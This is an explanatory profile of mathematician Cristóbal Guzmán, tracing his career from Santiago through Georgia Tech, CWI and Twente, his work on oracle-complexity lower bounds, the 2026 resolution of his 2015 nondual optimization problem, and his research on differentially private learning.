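# Cristóbal Guzmán: career and research in optimization and differential privacy

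## Who is Cristóbal Guzmán, and what path did his career take?

Cristóbal Guzmán is a Chilean mathematician and an associate professor in the Institute for Mathematical and Computational Engineering (IMC) at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (PUC) in Santiago. He studies how fast algorithms can solve optimization problems, and how much accuracy they lose by protecting the people whose data they use.

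Most of the dates in his career come from two sources. *Seminario* (2025), a notice of a talk by him from the Instituto de Ingeniería Matemática y Computacional (IMC), includes a short biography, and *Cristóbal Guzmán Paredes* is his profile at ANID, Chile's national research agency. The IMC biography omits his short early jobs, and the ANID profile omits a post in the Netherlands and another at Google.

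### Santiago and network congestion

Guzmán received his degree in mathematical engineering from the Universidad de Chile in 2010. His earliest paper listed in the computer science index dblp, under *Cristóbal Guzmán*, dates from 2011. He wrote it with Roberto Cominetti, who was then in the university's industrial engineering department. Cominetti now holds a joint professorship in the engineering school and IMC at Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, according to that university's page *Roberto Cominetti*, so he and Guzmán are colleagues again.

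In *Network Congestion Control with Markovian Multipath Routing*, Cominetti and Guzmán (2011) modelled rate control and routing, which the internet handles with separate protocols. TCP controls how fast each sender transmits by capping the number of unacknowledged packets it can have in flight, so the sender slows down when queues build up and acknowledgements come back late. IP chooses the route, normally the single path with the fewest hops, and updates that choice much more slowly.

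This works as long as routes ignore congestion. Once they respond to it, routes and sending rates depend on each other. If only one path is allowed, traffic can flip back and forth as each route fills up in turn. Splitting the traffic over several paths helps, but then it's not obvious whether the combined system has a stable equilibrium, or whether it has only one.

In the model, each link has a fixed travel time plus a queueing delay that grows with traffic. A sender's rate falls as the total queueing delay along the way rises. For one version of TCP, called Vegas, the rule is

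$$x = \frac{\alpha D}{q},$$

where $x$ is the sending rate, $D$ the fixed travel time, $q$ the queueing delay and $\alpha$ a constant, so doubling the queueing delay halves the rate. Routing happens one hop at a time. For each outgoing link, the model adds the current delay on that link to the average time still needed from its far end, and the packet takes the link with the smallest sum. The next hop depends only on where the packet is now and on random delays, which makes its journey a Markov chain (hence the title).

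Routing uses total delay, while rate control uses only queueing delay. Cominetti and Guzmán explain why with an example of two parallel links that have the same capacity, one much longer than the other. If routing depended only on queueing delay, it would split the traffic evenly, and slow acknowledgements from the long link would delay the whole transmission. With total delay, the short link carries more of the traffic until its queue makes its delay comparable to the long link's.

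The main theorem turns all of this into one problem in convex optimization, the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. A function $f$ is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph:

$$f(tx + (1-t)y) \le t f(x) + (1-t) f(y) \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so an algorithm that steadily reduces the function's value can't get stuck at a local minimum higher than the global one. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum. Cominetti and Guzmán showed that the equilibrium conditions for rates and routes are exactly the conditions for the minimum of a strictly convex function, whose variables are the congestion levels on the links. They also proved that this minimum exists, so the network has exactly one equilibrium.

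That result describes the equilibrium but doesn't by itself show that real traffic, with its delayed and noisy signals, would reach it. The paper does propose a distributed algorithm for finding the equilibrium, and it briefly sketches how engineers might adapt existing protocols to run it.

### Georgia Tech

Guzmán was already at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta when that paper went online in July 2011. He did a PhD there in Algorithms, Combinatorics and Optimization. According to ANID, he also worked part-time as a research assistant at TU Delft's Institute of Applied Mathematics in 2012 and full-time as an intern at IBM's Almaden Research Center in San José, California, in 2014. He taught a course in engineering optimization at Georgia Tech in 2015.

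Georgia Tech scheduled Guzmán's defense of his PhD thesis, *Information, Complexity and Structure in Convex Optimization*, for 30 March 2015, according to the university's *PhD Thesis Defense*. His advisors were Arkadi Nemirovski and Sebastian Pokutta of the School of Industrial and Systems Engineering. Nemirovski helped found the modern theory of convex optimization and, with D. Yudin, the theory of oracle complexity on which the thesis builds. His honours include the Fulkerson Prize (1982), the Dantzig Prize (1991), the John von Neumann Theory Prize (2003) and election to the US National Academy of Sciences (2020), according to Georgia Tech's *Arkadi Nemirovski*.

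Two other committee members, Santosh Vempala and Alexandre d'Aspremont, later wrote papers with Guzmán. The one with Vempala appeared as a preprint before the end of that year.

Nearly everything Guzmán has done since rests on oracle complexity, the number of queries that the best possible algorithm needs, in the worst case, to reach a given accuracy. Each query goes to a first-order oracle, which returns the function's value and gradient at whatever point the algorithm submits, and nothing else about the function. The gradient is the list of the function's slopes at that point, one for each variable. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so an algorithm minimizing the function moves the opposite way. (At a kink, where the slope isn't unique, a subgradient takes the gradient's place.) A proof that every algorithm needs at least a certain number of queries in the worst case is called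 a lower bound.

This accounting ignores arithmetic between queries, which makes it possible to prove statements about every algorithm at once, including those nobody has invented yet. Guzmán still counts this way. In *Differentially Private Stochastic Optimization*, Bassily, Guzmán and Menart (2021) measure the complexity of their methods in gradient evaluations and ignore all other operations.

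A one-variable example shows how more queries improve accuracy. Suppose a convex function has its minimum between 0 and 1. If the slope at 1/2 is positive, the function is rising there, so the minimum is to the left; if it's negative, the minimum is to the right. Each query halves the interval this way, so ten queries narrow it to a width of 1/1024.

With many variables a gradient still rules out a region, because a convex function always lies above its tangent plane:

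$$f(y) \ge f(x) + \langle \nabla f(x),\, y - x \rangle.$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient at $x$, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Any point $y$ for which that last term is positive is worse than $x$, so the algorithm can discard it. But halving the width of a region in all $d$ directions shrinks its volume by a factor of $2^d$, which takes about $d$ cuts if each removes half. With a million variables, that means about a million cuts for each halving, which is impractical. Large-scale methods instead aim for lower accuracy, in a number of steps that depends little or not at all on the number of variables.

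The price also depends on how one measures distance. The ℓp norm of a vector $x$ with entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$ is

$$\|x\|_p = \left( |x_1|^p + \dots + |x_d|^p \right)^{1/p}.$$

The vector (3, 4) has length 7 when $p = 1$ and length 5, the ordinary Euclidean length, when $p = 2$. As $p$ grows, the length falls towards 4, the largest entry. The ℓp ball is the set of vectors whose length is at most a given radius. In the plane it's a diamond for $p = 1$, a disc for $p = 2$ and a square for $p = \infty$. The differences between these shapes are small in two dimensions but very large in a million, where an optimal algorithm for one shape can be a poor choice for another. Guzmán's thesis extended the known lower bounds for smooth functions to the whole family of ℓp balls.

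### Amsterdam, PUC and the turn to privacy

Besides teaching in Atlanta in 2015, Guzmán held two postdoctoral posts that year, according to ANID. One was in the industrial engineering department of the Universidad de Chile, and the other was at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI), a research institute for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam. ANID gives only years, but he presumably went to Santiago first, since only the CWI post continued into 2016. At CWI he was in the Networks & Optimization group.

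He joined PUC as an assistant professor in 2016 and returned to CWI as a visiting professor in 2017. Facultad de Matemáticas UC's *Cristóbal Andrés Guzmán Paredes*, a staff profile whose latest publications and courses date from 2017, lists his fields as convex optimization, the analysis of algorithms, and congestion and equilibrium in networks. By 2025, IMC's biography listed large-scale convex optimization and "privacy-preserving machine learning" and did not mention congestion.

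In between, Guzmán spent a semester in 2019 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in California, as a visitor to the programme "Data Privacy: Foundations and Applications". Papers on privacy soon made up a large share of his output.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) connects this research with his earlier work. Fitting a model to data means minimizing its average error over all the records, and computing the exact gradient of that average requires going through the entire dataset. SGD instead estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen records, adjusts the model to reduce the error, and repeats with others. It takes little computation and is a standard way of training machine-learning models. But the finished model depends on the records, so someone who studies it may be able to learn about the people in them.

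Differential privacy limits that. The definition compares two datasets, $S$ and $S'$, that differ in one person's record. Arora, Bassily and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Generalized Linear Models Revisited*, state it in the usual form. A randomized algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

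$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(S') \in E] + \delta.$$

This means that the probability that the output lands in $E$ with one dataset is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the probability that it lands there with the other, plus a small term $\delta$. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped.

Suppose $E$ contains all the outputs that would lead an insurer to raise a certain patient's premium, and the chance of such an output is 20% when someone else's record replaces the patient's. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then $e^\varepsilon$ is about 1.105, so the chance with the patient's own record is at most about 22.1% plus $\delta$. The guarantee is only that taking part makes little difference, so the patient may still end up paying more. For example, a study can find that smokers fall ill more often, and an insurer can act on that whether or not a particular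 smoker took part.

Algorithms get this protection by adding randomness. In noisy SGD, random noise goes into each gradient, enough to hide the effect of any one record. The losses add up over repeated use of the data, and Bassily, Guzmán and Nandi (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, quote the standard rule for how fast. After $k$ steps that are each $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private, the whole procedure is $(\varepsilon', k\delta + \delta')$-private, where

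$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon \sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

and $\delta'$ is a further small allowance that the analyst chooses. With 100 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta'$ at one in a million, $\varepsilon'$ comes to about 0.54, where simply adding up the steps would give 1. Every use of the data costs something, in other words, and the fewer gradients an algorithm needs, the less noise it has to add to each for the same overall protection. For someone trained to count queries, it was a natural field to move into.

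### The Twente years

The sources disagree about whether Guzmán next worked at the University of Twente in Enschede, the Netherlands. According to IMC, he was tenure-track faculty there in 2021–22. ANID lists no such post and shows him working full time at PUC continuously since 2016. In April 2025, dblp still listed Twente first among his affiliations.

dblp is the easiest to discount. Its list of affiliations also includes CWI and the Universidad de Chile, and leaves out PUC, his employer for most of the past decade. It looks like a pile of old addresses that nobody has tidied.

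ANID's omission isn't good evidence that the job didn't exist either, because the same profile lists two students he supervised at Twente, Clément Lezane, a doctoral student from 2021, and Giorgio Micali, a master's student in 2021–22. The two 2021 papers with Raef Bassily and the 2022 paper by Arora and colleagues also give him a Twente email address and affiliations with both Twente's Department of Applied Mathematics and IMC.

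Guzmán worked at Twente while keeping his tie to PUC. During those years he had master's students in Santiago, and in 2021 he won a Chilean research grant. He may have been on leave from PUC, which would fit all the evidence, including ANID's record, which shows no break. Holding two appointments at once would explain the footnotes equally well, but would fit less easily with a full-time post in Chile. Neither university appears to have explained the arrangement publicly, and the double affiliation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

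The date of his return is just as vague. IMC dates the end of his Twente job to 2022, and he was a visiting researcher at Google the following year. Lezane stayed in Enschede and defended a thesis on first-order methods on 7 July 2025. The University of Twente's notice of the defence, *First order methods with non-euclidean geometry* (2025), lists "dr. C. Guzmán from the Catholic University of Chile" among the supervisors. D'Aspremont, who had sat on Guzmán's own committee ten years earlier, was also a supervisor.

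## What did his doctoral research prove, and how was the question he left open answered?

Guzmán's thesis is about the limits of first-order algorithms. The usual way to prove such limits, called lower bounds, is to act as the algorithm's adversary.

In a game of guessing a number from 1 to 1,000, an opponent can cheat by not choosing a number at the start. They answer each guess with "higher" or "lower", whichever leaves more numbers in play. The guesser can't catch them, because some number always fits all the answers, so even the best strategy needs ten guesses.

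In optimization the adversary plays the oracle and makes up the function as the algorithm runs. A simple version uses the unit ℓp ball and functions of the form

$$f(x) = \max_{1 \le i \le T} \xi_i x_i,$$

where each $\xi_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the adversary hasn't yet decided which. When the first query arrives, the adversary finds its largest coordinate in absolute value, sets the sign so that this term isn't negative, and returns the term's value and slope. The algorithm has now found out one sign and nothing about the others. Each later query uses up one more coordinate in the same way. At the last query one sign is still free, and the adversary sets it to keep the function's value at zero or above.

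But the function goes lower at the point with coordinates $-\xi_i / T^{1/p}$, which lies in the ball and where every term equals $-T^{-1/p}$. After $T$ queries the error is therefore at least $T^{-1/p}$. On the Euclidean ball ($p = 2$), an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 queries. The full proof also subtracts small penalties from the terms so that ties between them can't reveal extra signs, which weakens the bound by a constant factor. The argument needs at least as many variables as queries, as do nearly all the results below.

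### Smooth functions

These functions have kinks where the maximum switches from one term to another, and these kinks hide the signs. A smooth function's gradient changes gradually, so a query near a switch could reveal information about several terms at once. Before Guzmán's thesis, tight lower bounds for smooth functions existed essentially only for the Euclidean ball, and their proofs relied on the ball looking the same after any rotation, which isn't true of other ℓp balls.

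Guzmán and Nemirovski (2013), in *On Lower Complexity Bounds for Large-Scale Smooth Convex Optimization*, got round this by building the kinked function first and then rounding it off. They replaced $f$ with

$$\mathcal{S}_\chi[f](x) = \min_h \left[ f(x+h) + \chi\, \phi(h/\chi) \right],$$

where $\phi$ is a smooth bowl-shaped penalty and $\chi$ a small number. The result is smooth and differs from $f$ by at most a constant times $\chi$. Its value at $x$ also depends only on what $f$ does very close to $x$, so the adversary can still leave the unused terms undecided. The Euclidean version of this trick was standard. Guzmán and Nemirovski needed one that works for other norms, and they found a penalty that costs at most a factor of about $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of variables.

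If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, measured in the matching norm, their bound for $p \ge 2$ says that the error after $T$ queries is at least of order

$$\frac{L}{\min(p, \ln n)\; T^{1 + 2/p}}.$$

For $p = 2$ the bound is $1/T^2$, which Nesterov's accelerated gradient method achieves. As $p$ grows beyond 2, the exponent falls, reaching 1 for the box ($p = \infty$). For $p$ between 1 and 2, the bound stays at $1/T^2$, up to logarithms. Nemirovski had proved the bounds for finite $p \ge 2$ decades earlier, but the highly technical proofs were never published, except for the case $p = 2$.

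The box result matters for the conditional gradient method, which dates from 1956. At each step, the method finds the point of the feasible set that is lowest according to the current gradient and moves part of the way there. In a box, that point is a corner identified by the signs of the gradient. The method's error falls like $1/T$, more slowly than $1/T^2$, but Guzmán and Nemirovski showed that on a box no first-order method can improve on it by more than a factor of order $\ln n$, which is about 14 for a million variables. The abstract of his thesis, *Information, Complexity and Structure in Convex Optimization*, gives this as one of two major consequences, the other being that Nesterov's method is nearly optimal on the cross-polytope, the ℓ1 ball.

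### Coin flips and parallel queries

An adversary who adapts to each query can defeat a deterministic algorithm, but the case of randomized algorithms is less obvious. Nemirovski and Yudin had proved lower bounds for them that were weaker by a logarithmic factor. *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (Braun, Guzmán and Pokutta, 2014) removed that factor by choosing the function at random before the algorithm starts and then counting bits of information.

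They reduced the problem to guessing a hidden string of $M$ random bits. A player guesses some of the bits in an order of their choosing, and the oracle returns the position of the first mistake. The answer settles every bit up to that position and leaves the rest completely random. To settle at least $k$ new bits, the player must have guessed $k-1$ of them correctly, which has probability at most $1/2^{k-1}$. Adding up these probabilities gives

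$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2,$$

so an answer reveals two bits on average at most. A string of 1,000 bits therefore takes about 500 queries on average, however clever the player is.

The hidden signs in the functions above are such a string. A query point amounts to a guess at the signs, starting with those of the largest coordinates, and any sufficiently good solution reveals all of them. For functions with kinks on the ℓp ball, reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{\max(p,2)}$ queries. This is the same as the known worst-case number, so neither randomness nor knowing the distribution of functions in advance reduces it by more than a constant factor.

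This argument first assumes an oracle that returns the least informative slope at a kink. Theorem VI.3 extends it to every oracle that uses only local information about the function. The proof shifts each function by a tiny random amount, so that an algorithm lands exactly on a revealing kink with probability zero. The published proof had a gap. *Corrections to "Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization via Information Theory"* (2024), a two-page note by the same three researchers, closed it. The theorem still holds, and the earlier results for the special oracle never depended on this proof.

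An algorithm might also try to finish in fewer rounds by sending many queries at once. In *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization*, Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018) showed that, for nearly all the geometries of interest, large batches don't allow far fewer rounds, whether or not the algorithm is randomized and whether or not the function has kinks. Even when the batch size can grow as a polynomial in the number of variables, the number of rounds can't fall to a power of the logarithm of the usual count. In most cases, with enough variables, parallel queries reduce the number of rounds by at most a logarithmic factor.

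### The 2015 open problem

All the rates so far assume that one norm measures both the feasible set and the steepness of the function. In *Open Problem* (2015), published at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Guzmán asked what happens when they differ. Suppose the feasible set is an ℓp ball of radius $R$, and the function satisfies

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le G\, \|x - y\|_q,$$

so that $G$ caps its steepness in the ℓq norm. How many queries does it take to reach a given error?

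Such mismatches are common. For example, probability distributions lie in the ℓ1 ball, since their entries are nonnegative and add up to 1, but it's natural to measure the steepness of a function of them in Euclidean distance. Mismatches also come up in planning MRI scans and in sparse principal component analysis, a way of summarizing data with few variables.

Guzmán had lower bounds for these settings. For $p < q$ they say that the error after $T$ queries is at least of order

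$$\frac{GR}{T^{\theta}}, \qquad \theta = \frac1p - \max\left(0,\; \frac1q - \frac12\right).$$

The algorithm to compare with these lower bounds was mirror descent, Nemirovski and Yudin's extension of gradient descent to other norms. It is optimal, up to logarithms, when $p \ge q$. It is also optimal when $2 \le p < q$, although the 2015 problem listed that case as open. This is because the ℓq length of a vector is never more than its ℓp length when $p < q$, so a function with steepness at most $G$ in the ℓq norm satisfies the same bound in the ℓp norm. Mirror descent can then use the ℓp norm throughout, and its error of $GR/T^{1/p}$ matches the lower bound.

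The remaining case is $p$ smaller than both $q$ and 2. The same trick works, but mirror descent's rate is never better than $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the lower bound doesn't rule out a faster one. The gap is widest at $p = 1$ and $q \ge 2$, where $\theta = 1$. With $p = 1$, $q = 2$ and $GR = 1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 queries at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$ but only about 100 at the lower bound's rate of $1/T$. For $p = 1.5$ and $q = 2$, the lower bound's rate would require about 1,000. A better algorithm or a stronger lower bound could close the gap, and Guzmán conjectured that the faster rates were possible.

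The problem stayed open for eleven years, and there is a good reason why mirror descent and its relatives didn't settle it. Their standard analysis covers a harder game, in which the loss function can change every round, and measures regret: the player's total loss minus that of the best fixed point in hindsight. Suppose each round's loss is $x_1$ or $-x_1$, depending on a coin toss. The player can't predict the tosses, so their expected total is zero. But after $T$ tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about $\sqrt{T}$, and a fixed point chosen in hindsight would have gained that much. The average regret per round is then about $1/\sqrt{T}$, and no proof that goes through worst-case regret can give a faster rate. (This doesn't prove that mirror descent itself is slow, only that this kind of proof can't show it to be fast.)

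### The first answer

In September 2026, Bullins, Guzmán and two colleagues confirmed the conjecture for functions that may have kinks, in *The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings*. Their colleagues were David Martínez-Rubio of the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid and Mathieu Molina of Tel Aviv University.

They changed the game. An algorithm minimizing one fixed function doesn't face arbitrary losses: each answer gives it a tangent $\ell_t$ to the same function, and the function lies above all of its tangents. So they compared the player with the maximum of the tangents instead of their sum:

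$$R^{\max}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \min_u \; T \max_{t \le T} \ell_t(u).$$

The average of the query points still has an error of at most $R^{\max}_T / T$. In the coin-toss game, the maximum of $x_1$ and $-x_1$ is $|x_1|$, which is never negative. Once both have come up, there is nothing to gain in hindsight, so the $\sqrt{T}$ disappears.

Bullins and colleagues then showed that some strategy for this new game achieves the rate $GR/T^\theta$ up to logarithms, whenever $p < q$. Their proof bounds the game's value with the sequential fat-shattering dimension, a measure from learning theory of how many rounds an opponent can keep both answers to a yes-or-no question open by a given margin. This settles how many queries are necessary, but the only way they gave to compute the strategy takes time exponential in both the number of queries and the number of variables, which makes it impractical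 to run.

### A polynomial-time algorithm

The same month, Martínez-Rubio and Guzmán (2026) closed the practical gap, at least in theory, with a polynomial-time algorithm that uses nearly the same number of queries (*Stable Movement for Nondual Lipschitz Convex Optimization*).

It keeps every tangent it has seen. After queries $x_1, \dots, x_t$ with slopes $g_1, \dots, g_t$, it builds the model

$$m_t(x) = \max_{i \le t} \left\{ f(x_i) + \langle g_i, x - x_i \rangle \right\},$$

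which never rises above $f$. The lowest value found so far is an upper bound $U$ on the true minimum, and the model provides a lower bound $\ell$. The difference $\Gamma = U - \ell$ is the gap that the algorithm has to close, and it works in phases, each of which shrinks the gap by a constant fraction.

At the start of a phase the algorithm fixes two levels, one a quarter and the other three quarters of the way up the gap:

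$$h_- = \ell + \tfrac14 \Gamma, \qquad h_+ = \ell + \tfrac34 \Gamma.$$

The algorithm then computes the set $K$ of feasible points where the model is at most $h_-$. Any feasible point where the function is at most $h_-$ lies in $K$. The algorithm then queries a point $z$ in $K$.

If $f(z)$ is at most $h_+$, the upper bound has fallen by at least a quarter of the gap and the phase ends. If $f(z)$ is above $h_+$, the new tangent is above $h_+$ at $z$, but a point can stay in $K$ only if the tangent there is at or below $h_-$. The tangent must therefore drop by more than $\Gamma/2$ between $z$ and any point that remains in $K$. Its slope is at most $G$, so every remaining point, including the next query, is at least $\Gamma/(2G)$ away from $z$. A phase can also end when the model's minimum has risen by an eighth of the gap, which improves the lower bound. Either way, the gap falls to at most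 7/8 of what it was.

So each unsuccessful query forces the algorithm to move a certain distance. If it can keep its total movement small, it can't make many unsuccessful queries. Limiting this movement is a known problem in online algorithms called chasing nested convex sets, in which an opponent keeps shrinking a set and a player has to stay inside it while moving as little as possible.

The limit on unsuccessful queries depends on how the player chooses points. A bundle method that Lemaréchal, Nemirovski and Nesterov published in 1995 has the same phases, but moves to the nearest point of the new set each time, which limits the sum of the squared moves. With $G = R = 1$ and a gap of 0.02, each unsuccessful query forces a move of at least 0.01. A limit of 1 on the sum of the squared moves allows at most 10,000 such moves, while a limit of 1 on the sum of the moves themselves allows at most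 100.

For $p = 1$ and $q = 2$, a classical choice called the Steiner point works. It is the average, over all directions, of the point of $K$ that lies farthest in each direction. Earlier work had bounded its total movement by roughly the average width of the starting set times $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of variables. The ℓ1 ball is very thin in most directions, with an average width of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the total movement is about $R$, up to logarithms, however many steps there are. A phase with gap $\Gamma$ then needs about $GR/\Gamma$ queries. The gaps shrink geometrically, so the last phases account for most of the queries, and reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $GR/\varepsilon$ in total, which is the $1/T$ rate.

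For $p$ between 1 and 2, the Steiner point can move too far, by an amount that grows with the number of variables. Martínez-Rubio and Guzmán designed a replacement that splits each point into a few large coordinates and many small ones, and controls the two parts with different norms. They used ChatGPT and Codex, versions 5.5 and 5.6, for calculations, checks and ruling out dead ends. An AI also produced the entire first version of the analysis of the replacement's movement, and they rewrote the AI's proofs. They say most of the main ideas were their own, including the link to chasing convex sets.

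### How far the answer goes

The polynomial-time version estimates the average over directions by random sampling, so its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Guzmán's 2015 lower bounds covered only deterministic algorithms, which left open whether a randomized one could do even better. Martínez-Rubio and Guzmán ruled that out, apart from logarithmic factors, partly by reusing the approach Guzmán had developed with Braun and Pokutta.

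The running time also assumes a computer that performs each operation on exact real numbers in one step, which real machines don't. The rate is nearly optimal only when there are at least about as many variables as queries. With few variables, methods that steadily shrink the region containing the minimum need fewer queries.

The new algorithm can also be slow, even though its running time is polynomial. In the case $p = 1$, $q = 2$, each query point needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ random directions when $GR = 1$, and each direction requires solving a linear program. For an error of 0.01, that is 10,000 linear programs per query and about a million in all, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Mirror descent makes 100 times as many queries, but each step takes little computation. The new algorithm would therefore be worth using only where evaluating the function takes a great deal of computation.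 Martínez-Rubio and Guzmán say that they did not try to optimize the running time.

The 2015 question also covered smooth functions, where there was a similar gap between the lower bounds and the known algorithms. Martínez-Rubio, Guzmán and coauthors resolved that part efficiently in another 2026 paper, which builds on the movement results.

Eight days before the polynomial-time paper went online, a manuscript by other researchers dealt with quadratic functions for $p = 1$ and $q = 2$. It used the same split between large and small coordinates, which Martínez-Rubio and Guzmán say they had found independently. Nine days after the polynomial-time paper, Loginov and colleagues posted a solution for functions with kinks in the same case, also using the Steiner point. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, lists Guzmán's original question in its references, along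 with a paper on "mismatched geometry" that is probably the one by Loginov and colleagues.

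## How did he come to differential privacy, and what has he found?

Guzmán came to privacy from optimization, by asking whether an algorithm can find a minimum if it sees only averages over the data and never the records themselves. He did part of this work as an intern at IBM's Almaden Research Center. His coauthors were Vitaly Feldman, who was a researcher there, and Santosh Vempala, who had sat on his thesis committee.

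In *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala (2015) replaced the data with an oracle that answers statistical queries. The algorithm submits a function with values between −1 and 1, and the oracle returns its average over the population to within some tolerance. Gradient descent can use these answers because the gradient of an average error is the average of the individual gradients.

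Errors add up across the model's $d$ parameters, so if each entry of the gradient is off by $\tau$, the whole vector can be off by $\tau\sqrt{d}$ in Euclidean distance. Compensating for this requires estimates $\sqrt{d}$ times as accurate, and therefore $d$ times as many records. Feldman and colleagues avoided this by querying $2d$ carefully chosen combinations of the entries, so the accuracy needed no longer depends on $d$.

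Averages are also easy to make private, because changing one record among $n$ moves an average of such values by at most $2/n$, and a little noise hides the change. The paper applied this to local differential privacy, in which people randomize their own data before sharing it, so they don't have to trust the analyst. Google and Apple had recently adopted that approach in products. Privacy was still only one of several applications, and other researchers had already proved some of the results by more specialized arguments.

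### Stability

By 2020, the year after his semester at the Simons Institute, privacy had become more central to Guzmán's work. That year he published *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* with Raef Bassily of Ohio State University and with Feldman and Kunal Talwar, both then at Google. The paper analyses how much the model that SGD produces can change when one training record changes.

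An algorithm is stable if replacing one training record barely changes the model it produces. A stable algorithm also generalizes, meaning that its model does about as well on new data as on the training data. This is because, when a record is replaced with another from the same population, the new model has about the same error on the old record as the original model did, even though the new model was not trained on it.

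A more stable algorithm needs less noise to protect privacy, because the noise has to hide the difference between the two models. If the models are never more than a distance $s$ apart, noise proportional to $s/\varepsilon$ is enough.

For $T$ steps of size $\eta$ on $n$ records, with the feasible set's radius and the steepness of the loss both scaled to 1, the distance is at most

$$4\left(\eta\sqrt{T} + \frac{\eta T}{n}\right).$$

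The second term comes from the changed record, which SGD uses about $T/n$ times. Earlier work had found a bound of that form for smooth losses, where a short enough step never moves two points further apart. The first term is there because a step across a kink can move them further apart. Suppose the loss is $|x|$ and the two runs are at 0.01 and −0.01. A step of 0.1 takes them to −0.09 and 0.09, nine times as far apart. Bassily and colleagues also proved that, with enough parameters, SGD on losses with kinks can be this unstable.

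With the usual $n$ steps of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, the first term alone is as large as the radius of the feasible set, so the bound is useless. Taking more, smaller steps fixes this. For 10,000 records, 100 million steps of size $10^{-6}$ make both terms inside the brackets 0.01.

That trade-off led to a simple private algorithm: noisy SGD with $n^2$ steps. The noise in the gradients provides the privacy, and stability shows that the model still works on new data after so many passes. Ignoring constants and a logarithm of $1/\delta$, its error exceeds that of the best possible model by about

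$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon n}.$$

This is the best possible rate for private convex learning in Euclidean geometry. Bassily, Feldman, Talwar and Abhradeep Thakurta had established it in 2019, so the advance in 2020 was a simpler and slightly faster way to reach it when the loss has kinks.

The first term is the usual error from learning from a sample, and the second is the error that privacy adds. With $d = 10{,}000$ parameters and $\varepsilon = 1$, both are 0.01 at 10,000 records. At a million records they are 0.001 and 0.0001, so privacy increases the error by only a tenth. The two terms are equal when $n = d/\varepsilon^2$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the same model needs a million records before the privacy term is no longer the larger one.

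### Other norms and saddle points

The $\sqrt{d}$ in that formula is a serious problem for models with many parameters. In 2021 Guzmán, Bassily and Anupama Nandi asked whether it disappears when another ℓp norm measures distance. It does at $p = 1$, where Bassily and colleagues gave an algorithm whose error is about $\log(d)/(\varepsilon\sqrt{n})$. With 10,000 records, 100 million parameters and $\varepsilon = 1$, the Euclidean privacy term is 1, while this bound is about 0.18, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

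The algorithm is a private version of the conditional gradient method, which Guzmán had studied in his thesis. On the ℓ1 ball, each step only has to pick one of $2d$ corners. The algorithm can do this privately by adding noise to each corner's score and picking the corner with the best noisy score. The resulting error grows only logarithmically with the number of corners.

For any fixed $p$ above 1, however, the $\sqrt{d}$ factor reappears. This surprised them, because without privacy the error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for every $p$ from 1 to 2, apart from logarithmic factors at $p = 1$. For $p$ between 1 and 2, they gave a nearly optimal algorithm that reads the data only once. Hilal Asi and colleagues, working independently, had sharper bounds at $p = 1$ but a slower algorithm for $p$ between 1 and 2.

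Guzmán also worked with Bassily, Michael Menart, Raman Arora and Enayat Ullah on private learning for other kinds of models. Some of that work, including *Faster Rates of Convergence to Stationary Points in Differentially Private Optimization* (2022), deals with non-convex functions, for which the aim is only to find a point where the slope is nearly zero.

Another line of work studied saddle-point problems instead of minimization problems. In a saddle-point problem, one set of variables minimizes a function while another maximizes it. For example, one player can choose a model while the other chooses how much weight each group in the population gets. The second player puts the weight on whichever group the model serves worst, so the first player has to keep the error low for every group.

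Boob and Guzmán (2021) made the first systematic study of such problems under differential privacy, in *Optimal Algorithms for Differentially Private Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities and Saddle-Point Problems*. They reached the same rate as for private minimization, but only for the "weak gap", which measures how much the players could gain by changing their choices if they had to decide before seeing the data. The "strong gap" measures how much the players could gain by responding to the solution the algorithm actually produced, so it is more meaningful but harder to control. With a million records, 10,000 parameters and $\varepsilon = 1$, their best bounds were about 0.01 for the strong gap and 0.001 for the weak gap.

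Bassily, Guzmán and Menart then achieved the optimal rate for the strong gap in *Differentially Private Algorithms for the Stochastic Saddle Point Problem with Optimal Rates* (2023). They went beyond Euclidean geometry in *Private Algorithms for Stochastic Saddle Points and Variational Inequalities* (2024).

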